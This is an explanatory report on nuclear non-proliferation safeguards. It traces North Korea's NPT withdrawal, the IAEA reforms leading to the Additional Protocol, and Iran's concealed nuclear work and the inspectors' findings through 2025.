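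On 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces its statement in full. The government blamed Team Spirit, an American and South Korean military exercise that it called a rehearsal for nuclear war, and accused IAEA officials of siding with the United States. It argued that if it opened one military site, the Americans would demand another the next day.

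Blix replied that the safeguards agreement stayed in force during the three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the IAEA could not rule out diversion, and it sent both findings to the Security Council. In January 1992 the Council's members had promised "appropriate measures" if the IAEA notified them of a violation. On 11 May 1993 the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to invite North Korea to meet its obligations. The United States then opened talks with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

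The NPT has no provision for suspending a withdrawal, so the two sides disagreed about what North Korea had done. Western governments regarded it as a full party with all its previous obligations. North Korea maintained that it had left and was only delaying the withdrawal's effect while it talked to the Americans, as the anti-nuclear group WISE reported at the time. In a document circulated by the United Nations (1994), it claimed a "unique NPT status" under which inspectors could check only that it had diverted nothing since February 1993. The IAEA answered that the safeguards agreement "remained fully operative". The undeclared plutonium dated from before 1993, so North Korea's interpretation would have put it out of the inspectors' reach.

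In the spring of 1994 North Korea made that earlier period even harder to reconstruct. It shut down the 5-megawatt reactor to replace the fuel, and the IAEA asked to select a few hundred rods from known positions in the core to measure later. Rods that had been there since 1986 would show a different exposure from rods loaded after a secret unloading in 1989. North Korea refused and emptied the core within weeks, helped by a second unloading machine that Western intelligence had not known about. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods in the storage pond, but by then nobody could tell where in the core each rod had been.

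Albright estimated that this fuel held about 25 kg of plutonium, enough for four or five weapons. The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war. China and Japan opposed the American draft. Peh and Park recount that the Clinton administration also considered air strikes on Yongbyon but dropped the idea because of the likely consequences. As a penalty, the IAEA stopped technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea responded by leaving the agency, though not the treaty. That same week, former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung offered to freeze the program.

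### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring and eventually to dismantle them. In return, the United States would organize the supply of two large light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, and provide heavy oil until the reactors were running. The reactors would cost about $4 billion, mostly paid by South Korea and Japan.

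Inspectors would not see the two waste sites until builders had finished a significant part of the new reactors, which Fischer expected to take at least five to seven years. He thought the Americans had decided they could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, as long as it made no more. American critics complained that the United States was paying North Korea to stop something it should never have started, but Fischer notes that nobody seemed to have a credible alternative.

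The freeze on plutonium held for eight years. About 8,000 used fuel rods stayed in storage under surveillance, and North Korea apparently did no more work on the larger reactors. Shortly before the deal, Albright projected that if the reactors went ahead, the 5-megawatt reactor and the smaller of the two under construction could make about 265 kg of weapons-grade plutonium by the end of 2002. That was enough for more than 50 bombs at the 5 kg per bomb he assumed. The projection depended on the new reactor starting in 1997, which was optimistic for North Korean builders, but the freeze prevented a large arsenal even if they would have finished years late.

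But the deal also confined inspectors to the frozen plants, and North Korea was meanwhile pursuing uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. In 2005 Pakistan confirmed that the smuggling network of its scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with centrifuges in the 1990s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies*.

### From the enrichment dispute to the bomb

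In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium for weapons. Inspectors had no authority to look for the program, and its size was unknown. North Korea announced successful enrichment tests only in 2009, and by late 2010 outsiders had confirmed that a building at Yongbyon held about 2,000 centrifuges. The program was therefore real, but this later evidence does not show how far it had advanced by 2002.

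The accusation brought down the Agreed Framework. In December 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, disabled its surveillance equipment and ordered the inspectors out. It then restarted the reactor and began reprocessing the 8,000 rods. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* of January 2003 noted that the agency still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration.

That same month North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT with immediate effect. In 1993 it had suspended its three months' notice of withdrawal with one day left, and it treated the new announcement as ending that suspension. Others hold that a state that has stayed in the treaty for almost ten years must give a fresh three months' notice, and the World Nuclear Association accordingly dates the withdrawal to April 2003. The parties to the treaty have never agreed on North Korea's status. Article X, the withdrawal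 clause, does not explicitly bar a state from leaving while it is in breach.

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. It shut down the Yongbyon reactor again under a February 2007 deal, and IAEA staff returned to confirm the shutdown. But negotiators could not agree on how to verify the rest of the program. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009 and tested a second device that May. It carried out four more tests by September 2017.

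### What North Korea has now

No IAEA inspector has been in North Korea since 2009. The agency relies on satellite images and open sources, as The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) explains. Its main concern now is uranium. North Korea has a second enrichment site at Kangson, near Pyongyang, and an annex there appears to have started operating in January 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*.

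On 3 June 2026 North Korean leader Kim Jong Un toured another new enrichment plant, which the IAEA and the research group VERTIC matched to a building at Yongbyon. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports that VERTIC put the capacity of all the known plants at about 90,900 SWU a year. That could yield about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, or some 13 significant quantities. In November IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said North Korea had also extended its original plant at Yongbyon, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). Builders had started in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October.

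Plutonium now contributes much less. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) puts the yield of a recent reprocessing campaign at 4 to 6 kg. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* reports that the Federation of American Scientists estimated in March 2026 that North Korea had about 60 warheads. An estimate from January 2025 was about 50, with enough material for up to 90. All these numbers are uncertain because analysts can measure a building's roof from space but cannot see how many centrifuges are working under it or how much uranium goes into each warhead.

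### Did the treaty fail?

Peh and Park argue that the NPT and the IAEA should be judged by whether they detect violations and make them public, because neither has the power to punish a state. By that standard, they worked in North Korea, though many writers consider it the NPT's clearest failure because a party to the treaty built the bomb. Inspectors exposed the false declaration, and their findings gave the Security Council a basis for action that did not depend on one government's intelligence. The findings also helped the United States win support for the Agreed Framework, which delayed the program. The World Nuclear Association likewise presents the case as a success for safeguards.

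PNNL, a US government laboratory, draws nearly the opposite lesson in a training page, which says Iraq and North Korea showed that the IAEA "was not equipped to detect undeclared nuclear activities". The record supports both lessons. The inspectors were very good at detecting lies about plants they were allowed to enter, but American satellites had to find the hidden waste sites, and the inspectors missed the centrifuges. Peh and Park blame the Agreed Framework's restrictions for the missed centrifuges. Their explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because inspectors with ordinary powers had also missed Iraq's enrichment program.

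Peh and Park also make the detection sound more complete than it was. They attribute an estimate of 7 to 14 kg of separated plutonium to IAEA officials. They cite a paper by Albright, but the range there is his own estimate of the plutonium in fuel that North Korea might have unloaded. The IAEA said it could not tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms, and North Korea prevented it from finding out.

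Detection was also late, because North Korea had separated the plutonium before inspectors arrived. This delay supports Peh and Park's case, though. From 1987 anyone could see, without laboratory analysis, that North Korea had no safeguards agreement. Other governments complained, notably at the treaty's 1990 review conference, but imposed no penalty. In 1993, with much better evidence, they again complained but imposed no penalty.

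Peh and Park are right that more sampling would not have changed the outcome. China could veto any sanctions, North Korea had little trade to lose, and an oil embargo or an air strike might have started a war. Their conclusion that the system worked is harder to accept, because safeguards are also meant to deter, and the risk of discovery does not deter a state that expects to go unpunished. Their study ends in 2003, before North Korea's first nuclear test. The Security Council imposed sanctions after that test, but its members have since come to disagree on many other issues. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) noted that the committee overseeing those sanctions had no chair because the members could not agree on who should run the Council's committees that year.

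## What changed in safeguards after Iraq and North Korea?

In 1991 the IAEA could check a state's nuclear material records at the sites the state had declared. Its only means of looking elsewhere was the special inspection, which it seldom used. By 1997 its member states had agreed to report new plants earlier and to let inspectors test dust for traces of nuclear work. They had also drawn up the Additional Protocol, a new agreement that opens many more buildings to inspectors. But they rejected several powers the agency had requested, and any state may decline the Protocol.

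### The Board's first decisions

Hans Blix began strengthening safeguards with powers the IAEA already had. In February 1992 the Board of Governors reaffirmed the agency's right to conduct special inspections but said they "should only occur on rare occasions". Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, could not tell whether the governors expected few violations or wanted inspectors to treat the power as a last resort. If they meant a last resort, a request for a special inspection would amount to an accusation, and North Korea took the agency's request that way a year later.

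Blix also wanted to use information that governments gathered with satellites and spies. Some governors opposed this, and the Board left it out of its decision. The German governor then put on record that Blix had the authority, and even the duty, to use information from any source. Within a year the Board was looking at American satellite pictures of Yongbyon, which made it clear that inspectors did not work only from what inspected states told them.

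The Board also changed the rules on when states should report new plants at the same February 1992 meeting. Until then, a state normally had to send the IAEA the design of a new plant no later than 180 days before it brought in nuclear material. Iraq's second electromagnetic plant, at Ash Sharqat, was far along in 1991 but held no uranium, so Iraq had no firm duty to report it yet. The Board called on states to tell the IAEA as soon as they decide to build or alter a plant, and to send a full design questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts. Specialists call this rule modified Code 3.1, after its place in the subsidiary arrangements, the detailed rules that each state settles with the IAEA.

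Germany and Canada had doubted that anyone could say which information mattered so early in a project, and India thought the information too trivial to justify the expense. But the earlier reporting deadline makes unreported construction a violation in itself. Under the old rule, a state found with a half-built enrichment plant could still say it meant to declare the plant later. The new rule's weakness was that each state had to write the new wording into its own arrangements.

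Blix got much less of what he wanted on trade. In January 1992 his staff proposed that states report their production, imports and exports of nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and that inspectors check that the equipment was where it should be. Canada, Russia and the United States doubted that such checks would justify the cost. Mexico objected to using a list drawn up by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. Blix asked the governors what price they were prepared to pay for confidence that the risk of proliferation was small. In February 1993 they agreed that states would voluntarily report their trade in nuclear material and their exports of equipment, with no routine checks. According to the IAEA Bulletin, 52 states had taken part by late 1999.

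### South Africa opens its doors

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 after years of running enrichment plants outside safeguards. That September the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, asked Blix to verify that the country's list of nuclear material was complete. To do this, inspectors had to reconstruct years of unmonitored production.

The South African government let IAEA inspectors go wherever they asked and take samples. It did not at first mention that it had built nuclear weapons, and arguably did not have to, since it had already dismantled them. But the inspectors asked about a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert that had been covered with a concrete pad and turned into a vehicle workshop. They also asked about an abandoned building just outside the fence of the Pelindaba nuclear center, where scientists had once run chain-reaction experiments.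 These questions, along with some discrepancies in the nuclear material accounts, helped persuade the government to announce in 1993 that it had made six nuclear weapons and taken them apart. The IAEA then brought in weapons experts, interviewed former managers and workers, and found no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that inspectors can reach reasonable assurance about a country if it gives them broad access. That conclusion is fair, but South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it. North Korea faced similar questions in the same period and refused access. Reformers could still learn from South Africa which sources had been useful: old operating records, buildings outside the declared sites, samples, and people willing to talk.

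### Programme 93+2

In April 1993 a group of outside experts advised Blix on how to detect undeclared work, and that autumn he set up a team of a manager, six task officers and some lawyers to test their ideas. The team had two years, so the IAEA called the project Programme 93+2.

Governments wanted better detection without spending more. Experts had suggested that if inspectors could be confident a country had no hidden reprocessing plant, they could check its spent fuel less often and use the time elsewhere.

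The team mapped the known routes to weapons material and listed the equipment and supplies each step would require and the traces it would leave. Inspectors could then compare a state's account of its nuclear program with what such a program would need. For instance, a country that makes centrifuge rotors but declares no enrichment would have to explain what the rotors are for.

In March 1995 the IAEA's Board agreed that safeguards should verify the "correctness and completeness" of what states declare. In May the agency's staff divided the program's measures into two parts. The IAEA could carry out Part 1 under its existing agreements, without new consent. This part included environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access, cameras that send their data to Vienna, more unannounced visits, and the study of newspapers, journals and satellite pictures. Part 2 covered information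 and access that went beyond those agreements.

IAEA staff asked for a new legal agreement with each state to put Part 2 into effect. They advised against reading the old agreements more broadly, because each is a contract between two parties and the agency cannot reinterpret it alone. They also advised against asking states for permission case by case, because a state can withdraw its permission, presumably just when inspectors need it most.

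### From a wipe to a single particle

Environmental sampling was probably the most valuable measure in Part 1. Before 1991, only intelligence services had analyzed individual particles from such samples. The IAEA first used the method in Iraq, and similar samples exposed North Korea's false plutonium declaration. Trials in 12 countries followed. The legal basis for sampling was a phrase in the old model agreement that lets inspectors use "other objective methods" proved to be technically feasible.

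Handling uranium or plutonium releases microscopic particles, even in a clean plant. They settle on ledges, pipes and floors, and some remain after repeated washing. An inspector in fresh gloves wipes a surface with a square of clean cotton cloth and seals it in plastic bags. The IAEA's clean laboratory near Vienna screens the cloth for radioactivity and sends samples to partner laboratories under code numbers, so that analysts do not know which country the samples came from.

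In one common method, analysts move particles from the cloth onto a small disc and fire a beam of charged atoms at it. The beam knocks atoms out of each particle. A magnet then sorts the atoms by mass, as in Iraq's separators at Tarmiya, and a detector counts how many there are of each. A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimeter across weighs a few trillionths of a gram, but it still contains more than ten billion uranium atoms. The result is a simple ratio:

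*enrichment = U-235 atoms ÷ all uranium atoms*

A particle at 60%, for instance, means that somebody, somewhere, enriched uranium far beyond what a power reactor needs.

Analysts look at particles one by one because an average can hide the one that matters. Suppose a cloth picks up 100 particles of equal size, 99 of natural uranium and one enriched to 90%. If the laboratory dissolves them all together, it gets:

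*(99 × 0.7% + 1 × 90%) ÷ 100 ≈ 1.6%*

That looks like slightly enriched fuel. Measured separately, the one particle stands out at once.

Sampling has limits. The isotope ratio shows what kind of uranium was present but not how it reached the site, and particles can travel on secondhand machines and people's clothes. A state may also have an innocent explanation that takes inspectors months to check. Sampling works best in or near the building where the work took place, so inspectors first need to know which building to sample.

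### Bargaining over the Protocol

In June 1996 Blix gave the Board a draft of the new agreement. The Board passed it to a committee open to all member states, which worked on it from July 1996 to April 1997. The Board approved the result in May 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) attributes the committee's speed to the fairly complete draft it started with.

The main complaint was about fairness. Germany, Japan and other countries with large nuclear industries would have to report far more than before, while the five nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept anything. Of the 32 governments that spoke at the Board's June 1996 meeting, 28 raised this point. Brazil proposed that the agreement take effect only once 50 or 60 states had concluded it. The United States, Britain and France promised to accept measures of their own, and all five nuclear-weapon states eventually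 brought Protocols into force. The American Protocol includes every measure, whereas China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their links with other countries. India and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, refused to be covered.

Developing countries also feared that inspections would reduce funding for technical aid. Others worried about inspections of their companies. Brazil said that one of its nuclear installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private firms, and that no country would open all of them to inspectors. Germany had warned in 1993 that the IAEA might come to look like an "international police force". According to the German researcher Oliver Meier, cited by Rosenthal and colleagues, Germany stalled until President Bill Clinton telephoned Chancellor Helmut Kohl.

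The paper lists American leadership first among the reasons for success. That emphasis is unsurprising, since the paper was written for the US Department of Energy, but the call to Kohl supports it. Iraq's defeat also helped, because it left Iraq, the most obvious opponent, with no influence in Vienna.

The committee's final text left out several proposals. One would have required states to describe factories and military installations near their nuclear sites. Another, which the United States strongly supported, would have covered dual-use equipment, meaning goods such as machine tools that have both nuclear and ordinary uses. The text also has no routine checks on imports. The omissions on equipment and imports matter because Iraq had built much of its program from such purchases.

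### What a state declares

A state with a Protocol in force has to tell the IAEA about its whole nuclear industry, including parts that contain no uranium at all:

- **Mines and ore.** It reports the location and output of its uranium mines and mills, and larger stocks of uranium too impure for full accounting. Iraq had secretly used more than 100 tons of such material.
- **Research.** It describes fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, such as spinning empty centrifuges, if the government pays for it, authorizes it or controls it. For private research, the duty covers only enrichment, reprocessing and some waste treatment, and the state need only make every reasonable effort to find out.
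- **Buildings.** It provides a map of each nuclear site and says what every building is for.
- **Manufacturing.** It reports the scale of 15 listed activities, such as making centrifuge rotors or electromagnetic separators. About half the list concerns enrichment.
- **Exports.** Every three months it reports its exports of specialized nuclear equipment. It confirms imports only if the IAEA asks.
- **Plans.** It outlines how its nuclear industry should develop over the next ten years.

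A dishonest state can still leave things out, but the more it has to declare, the more statements it makes that others can contradict. If an exporter reports selling centrifuge parts to a country that has declared no enrichment work, the IAEA can ask the buyer to confirm the purchase and say where the parts are. If the answer makes no sense, inspectors have grounds to investigate on site. Export reporting would still have missed parts of Iraq's program, since its rough iron castings would not have counted as specialized equipment and its German centrifuge drawings were not equipment at all.

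### Where inspectors may go

The Protocol calls the new visits complementary access. The rules depend on the kind of place:

| Place | Grounds for a visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared nuclear site | To check that nothing undeclared is there; inspectors need no suspicion | 24 hours, or 2 hours if they are already inspecting the site |
| Mines, ore mills and other declared places with nuclear material | The same | 24 hours |
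| Declared workshops and research without nuclear material | A question about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it | 24 hours |
| Anywhere else in the country | The same, and inspectors start by taking environmental samples | 24 hours |

In exceptional cases, inspectors can give less than two hours' notice at a site. States must also issue them multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so a consulate can no longer give days of warning by delaying an application.

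A state may ask for managed access, under which it can shroud equipment, switch off screens or steer inspectors around a sensitive area. It may do this for safety or security, to protect commercial secrets, or to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. Inspectors must still be able to establish that nothing undeclared is going on. The idea came partly from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries had just finished negotiating and which Blix had cited as a model.

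### What inspectors still may not do

The Protocol gives no general right to search a country. Inspectors may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and they need a specific question or inconsistency to visit a place the state never listed. They normally have to let the state explain first. They may then take samples, and they may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples don't settle the matter. If the state says it cannot let them in, inspectors cannot force entry, as before, but the state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them nearby or by other means.

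Wide-area sampling could in principle find a hidden facility without a prior lead on its location. Inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation over a large region and look for traces of it. But Britain, India and China had questioned the technique during the talks, and the Protocol bars the IAEA from requesting it until the Board has approved the method and procedures. The reporting lists also cover the production of nuclear material but not work on the weapon itself, so inspectors have no list of bomb-making equipment.

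The new rules would have given inspectors access to every building at Tuwaitha in Iraq, but Tarmiya was not on a declared site. Rosenthal and colleagues say that at least one government already suspected Tarmiya before the Gulf War, and they doubt that the IAEA could have followed up such a tip at the time without much stronger evidence. Under a Protocol, inspectors would still have needed the tip, but they could have acted on weaker evidence and asked to take swipe samples at the "transformer factory".

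### Judging a state as a whole

The IAEA publishes yearly conclusions about the states it inspects. If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the agency will conclude only that *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Where a Protocol is in force, it can also assess whether there are signs of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. If it finds none, it concludes that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, which specialists call the broader conclusion.

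The conclusion that a country has no hidden reprocessing is a judgment from evidence, and Blix had told the Board that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance. But the conclusion has practical value for the state. Laura Rockwood, the former IAEA lawyer, explains in her Arms Control Association article that once inspectors reach it, they can cut their visits to an ordinary power reactor from four a year to one. The experts had proposed this trade in 1993.

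To reach such a conclusion, analysts have to consider a country's reactors, mines, laboratories, trade and publications together. From about 2005 the IAEA called this the state-level concept, and in 2010 it planned to extend it to all states. The agency would tailor inspections to each country instead of treating every plant of the same type alike.

At the 2012 General Conference, Russia and some other countries objected. They argued that inspectors who treat countries differently may make political and subjective judgments, perhaps based on intelligence from a rival. They also asked who had approved the change. Rockwood found Russia's challenge surprising, since Russia had supported the early reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive agreement itself.

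The IAEA answered in reports of 2013 and 2014 that inspectors would gain no new rights and that differences in treatment would rest on six objective factors, including a state's nuclear facilities and technical abilities, the type of agreement it has, and its cooperation with inspectors. This is a good reply on facilities, which anyone can count, but cooperation is harder to score without some judgment, so the objection is still partly valid. But the old approach was also uneven, because it sent inspectors most often to the countries with the most nuclear plants, however open these countries were, and paid little attention to a country with one small reactor, even if it was hiding a great deal.

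Some critics went further and argued that inspectors may follow up signs of undeclared work but may not look for them. Rockwood calls this argument disingenuous. Blix had answered the same attitude in 1995 with the old joke about a man who looks for his lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

### Who has accepted the Protocol

Australia was the first state to sign an Additional Protocol, on 23 September 1997, according to a note accompanying the IAEA's *Draft Model Protocol* (1997). By 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with Protocols in force, 138 of which had comprehensive safeguards agreements. South Korea's Protocol led it to disclose undeclared experiments in 2004.

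The broader conclusion has spread more slowly. The IAEA drew it for 75 states for 2024, with Morocco the newest, and was still evaluating 61 others that had Protocols. The agency reached no conclusion at all for 15 states that year, according to a table by the Japanese research agency JAEA. Those 15 still use an old exemption that suspends most inspection rights in countries with little nuclear material.

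Inspectors have more facilities to cover than they used to. In 1999, they made just over 2,200 inspections, and more than 900 facilities were under safeguards. In 2024, they carried out over 3,000 verification activities of all kinds at more than 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025). Governments kept the safeguards budget almost flat in real terms from the late 1980s through the 1990s, and Rockwood describes it as still static in 2005.

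Rosenthal and colleagues counted six NPT parties that had more than one nuclear facility and no Protocol in force in March 2009: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico has since brought one into force. The others' reservations partly go back to the negotiations, when Algeria complained that developing countries would again bear the brunt and Brazil wanted access only for proven inconsistencies. Egypt also objects to taking on more inspections while Israel stays outside the NPT, and Brazil has said that the nuclear powers should first make progress on disarmament. These reasons may well be sincere, but a state with something to hide could give the same ones, and the IAEA cannot make any of these states sign. Iran did sign, but according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), it ignores Security Council and Board resolutions calling on it to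 implement its Protocol.

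## What did Iran conceal, and what can inspectors say about it now?

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. For nearly two decades before 2003, it secretly imported uranium, enriched a little of it and separated a little plutonium. The IAEA also concluded that Iran had studied how to build a bomb. Inspectors eventually learned a good deal about those years, but they know much less about the program today and have not seen Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium since June 2025.

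### Natanz, Arak and Kalaye Electric

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told a press conference that Iran was building secret nuclear sites. One was an enrichment plant at Natanz with underground halls for centrifuges. Another, at Arak, was to make heavy water for a type of reactor well suited to producing plutonium. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026) notes that some of the group's claims proved accurate, and that former American officials said the US government already knew about at least some of the sites. Inspectors visited the sites in February 2003.

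Building Natanz in secret did not in itself break the rules, because Iran was still under the old 180-day rule on reporting new plants. It accepted the stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, that same February. But engineers would hardly build a plant for thousands of centrifuges without first testing the machines with uranium, and Iran had declared no such tests.

Iran had tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that was nominally a watch factory. It first claimed that the workshop had only made centrifuge parts. It put off environmental sampling there until August 2003, after its staff had renovated the building. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with imported uranium gas. It attributed the highly enriched particles in the samples to secondhand parts from abroad, which came through the smuggling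 network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Tests on Pakistani centrifuge parts later largely supported this explanation.

By November 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had a long list of Iranian violations. Iran had imported natural uranium without reporting it and had enriched some with lasers. It had also irradiated uranium in the Tehran research reactor and separated plutonium from it. The quantities were small, and ElBaradei later reported that Iran had corrected these breaches. These breaches are the best-established part of the case because Iran admitted to much of the work.

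Iran avoided referral to the Security Council for more than two years. In October 2003 it promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment, cooperate with inspectors and sign the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA's Board of Governors delayed referring the case. Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found it in non-compliance, and on 4 February 2006 it reported the case to the Council. Two days later Iran announced that it would stop applying the Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified.

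Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council adopted six resolutions, four of which imposed sanctions. They required Iran to suspend enrichment, but Iran kept enriching uranium, arguing that the NPT gave it a right to peaceful nuclear technology. That objection had some merit against the IAEA Board's earlier requests, which included steps that no existing agreement required. But the Council could make suspension compulsory, because obligations under the UN Charter override those under other treaties.

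### Fordow and the date of a decision

In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Days later the American, British and French leaders revealed that their intelligence services had been watching the site. President Barack Obama said its size and layout did not fit a peaceful program. Iran replied that it wanted a protected backup because other countries were threatening to bomb its nuclear sites, and that it had declared the plant in good time.

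Iran's claim to have declared Fordow in time rests on its March 2007 announcement that it was going back to the old 180-day rule. Under its safeguards agreement, Iran and the IAEA can change such arrangements only jointly. ElBaradei called the late notice "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations. The Board agreed in November 2009 but made no formal finding of non-compliance. Earlier that year, in a similar dispute over two reactors, the IAEA's legal adviser had said that withholding design information was hard to call a breach in itself.

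Even if Iran could lawfully go back to the old rule, the date it decided to build Fordow still matters. If Iran made that decision before March 2007, the stricter rule applied and Iran broke it. The IAEA asked for information about the decision, but by November 2015 Iran had not supplied all of it.

### The weapons studies

From 2005 the IAEA also had documents from the United States and other governments about work that seemed to concern a nuclear weapon. The subjects included research on high explosives and calculations of how neutrons behave in compressed material. Iran disputed the authenticity of some of this evidence and denied any work on nuclear weapons. It also said that a full answer would expose secrets about its conventional forces and missiles. The agency proposed ways to protect those secrets, but Iran did not provide the information.

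Much of this work needs no uranium, so inspectors have limited authority to investigate it. ElBaradei said in 2005 that the IAEA had no all-encompassing mandate "to look for every computer study on weaponization".

In November 2011 the IAEA published its evidence in detail and judged it credible overall. In its final assessment, in December 2015, it concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organization suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive device. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills, and the IAEA found no credible sign of it after 2009.

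American intelligence was blunter in 2007, judging that Iranian military bodies had worked on nuclear weapons under government direction until the fall of 2003 and then stopped. The State Department had gone further in 2005, concluding that Iran was still pursuing a weapon and had broken the NPT's ban on seeking help to make one. Its argument relied heavily on inferring Iran's purpose from its secrecy. Not all experts accept that method, and the treaty doesn't designate anyone to settle disputes over whether a country has broken it.

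### What the 2015 deal added

The Board closed its inquiry into the weapons studies on 15 December 2015 to clear the way for the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear deal Iran had reached that July with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The deal took effect in January 2016.

| | Under the deal | By June 2025 |
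|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | About 60% |
| Enriched uranium | 202.8 kg | More than 9,000 kg |
| Enrichment sites | Main plant at Natanz | Main plant at Natanz, a pilot plant and Fordow |
| Centrifuges for enrichment | 5,060 of the oldest type | More of the oldest type, plus several advanced types |
| Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1 | Iran applied both | Iran had stopped both in February 2021 |

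The deal also let inspectors monitor more than the Additional Protocol routinely covers. They tracked uranium ore concentrate, heavy water and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and installed electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. The workshops mattered because centrifuges contain no nuclear material until someone installs them and feeds in gas. Inspectors who count rotors during production can tell whether machines have gone missing, perhaps to a hidden plant. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this monitoring, including the Protocol, at €10.4 million a year.

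According to official reports, Iran was complying with the deal until July 2019. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and about a year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. Iran argued that a clause in the deal let it stop meeting its commitments if sanctions were reimposed. France, Germany and Britain rejected that reading, though the Congressional Research Service quotes the US government as accepting it.

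The main setback for inspectors came in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Protocol and ended the extra monitoring. Under a temporary arrangement, the IAEA's cameras kept running, but Iran kept the recordings and would hand them over if the deal was revived. In June 2021, an attack that Iran called terrorism damaged the cameras at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj. Iran removed them and kept inspectors out for months. In June 2022, after the Board criticized Iran over undeclared uranium, Iran had the agency remove all the equipment installed for the deal.

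By then the IAEA had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what exists and where. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that inspectors could not restore that record for centrifuges, heavy water or ore concentrate. So even before Iran was bombed, the agency did not know how many centrifuges the country had.

### The archive and four undeclared places

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large archive of papers and disks about Iran's past weapons work. That April, shortly before the United States left the nuclear deal, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the archive as proof that Iran had lied about never seeking a bomb. Iran called the documents fake. Most of them concerned the period up to 2003, so even if genuine they did not show that Iran was building a weapon in 2018, but they contained new details that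 inspectors could check.

In 2019 the IAEA began asking about four places that Iran had never declared: Turquzabad, Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian. Inspectors used the Protocol, which Iran was still applying, to take samples at the first three in 2019 and 2020. The IAEA (2025) reports that they found particles of processed uranium at all three. Iran had already cleared Lavisan-Shian extensively. In 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles at Marivan, and the agency stopped pursuing its questions about that site.

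In November 2024 the Board asked for a full account of the unresolved issues, and Grossi delivered it on 31 May 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) describes a 22-page report with new detail on all four places and their relevance to weapons. Grossi concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three of them, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and that the three had been part of "an undeclared, structured programme" that ran until the early 2000s.

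According to the same report, Iran kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from that program at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. It then moved the items, and the IAEA does not know where they went. Inspectors also could not account for some of the uranium that Iranian scientists used between 1995 and 2000 in undeclared experiments to make uranium metal. Iran resolved this discrepancy in February 2024 by supplying corrected figures, but withdrew them that October.

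Iran's official reply, the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, argues that nobody has credible evidence of diversion or of any proliferation risk in the open issues, and points to the 2015 final assessment. In letters to the IAEA, Iran said it had looked for the source of the particles but not found it, and that sabotage was the likely explanation. It called the documents behind the agency's questions Israeli forgeries.

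The forgery claim does not explain the particles, because the IAEA's own inspectors collected them. Sabotage could explain them in principle, but Iran inferred sabotage from having found no other explanation, and by clearing the sites, it made any explanation harder to check. The Board's 2015 decision did not settle questions about uranium that inspectors found only later. Iran is right, though, that the program in question ended some twenty years ago. The IAEA has established that Iran hid nuclear material and has not accounted for all of it, which is a much narrower claim than saying Iran was building a bomb in 2025.

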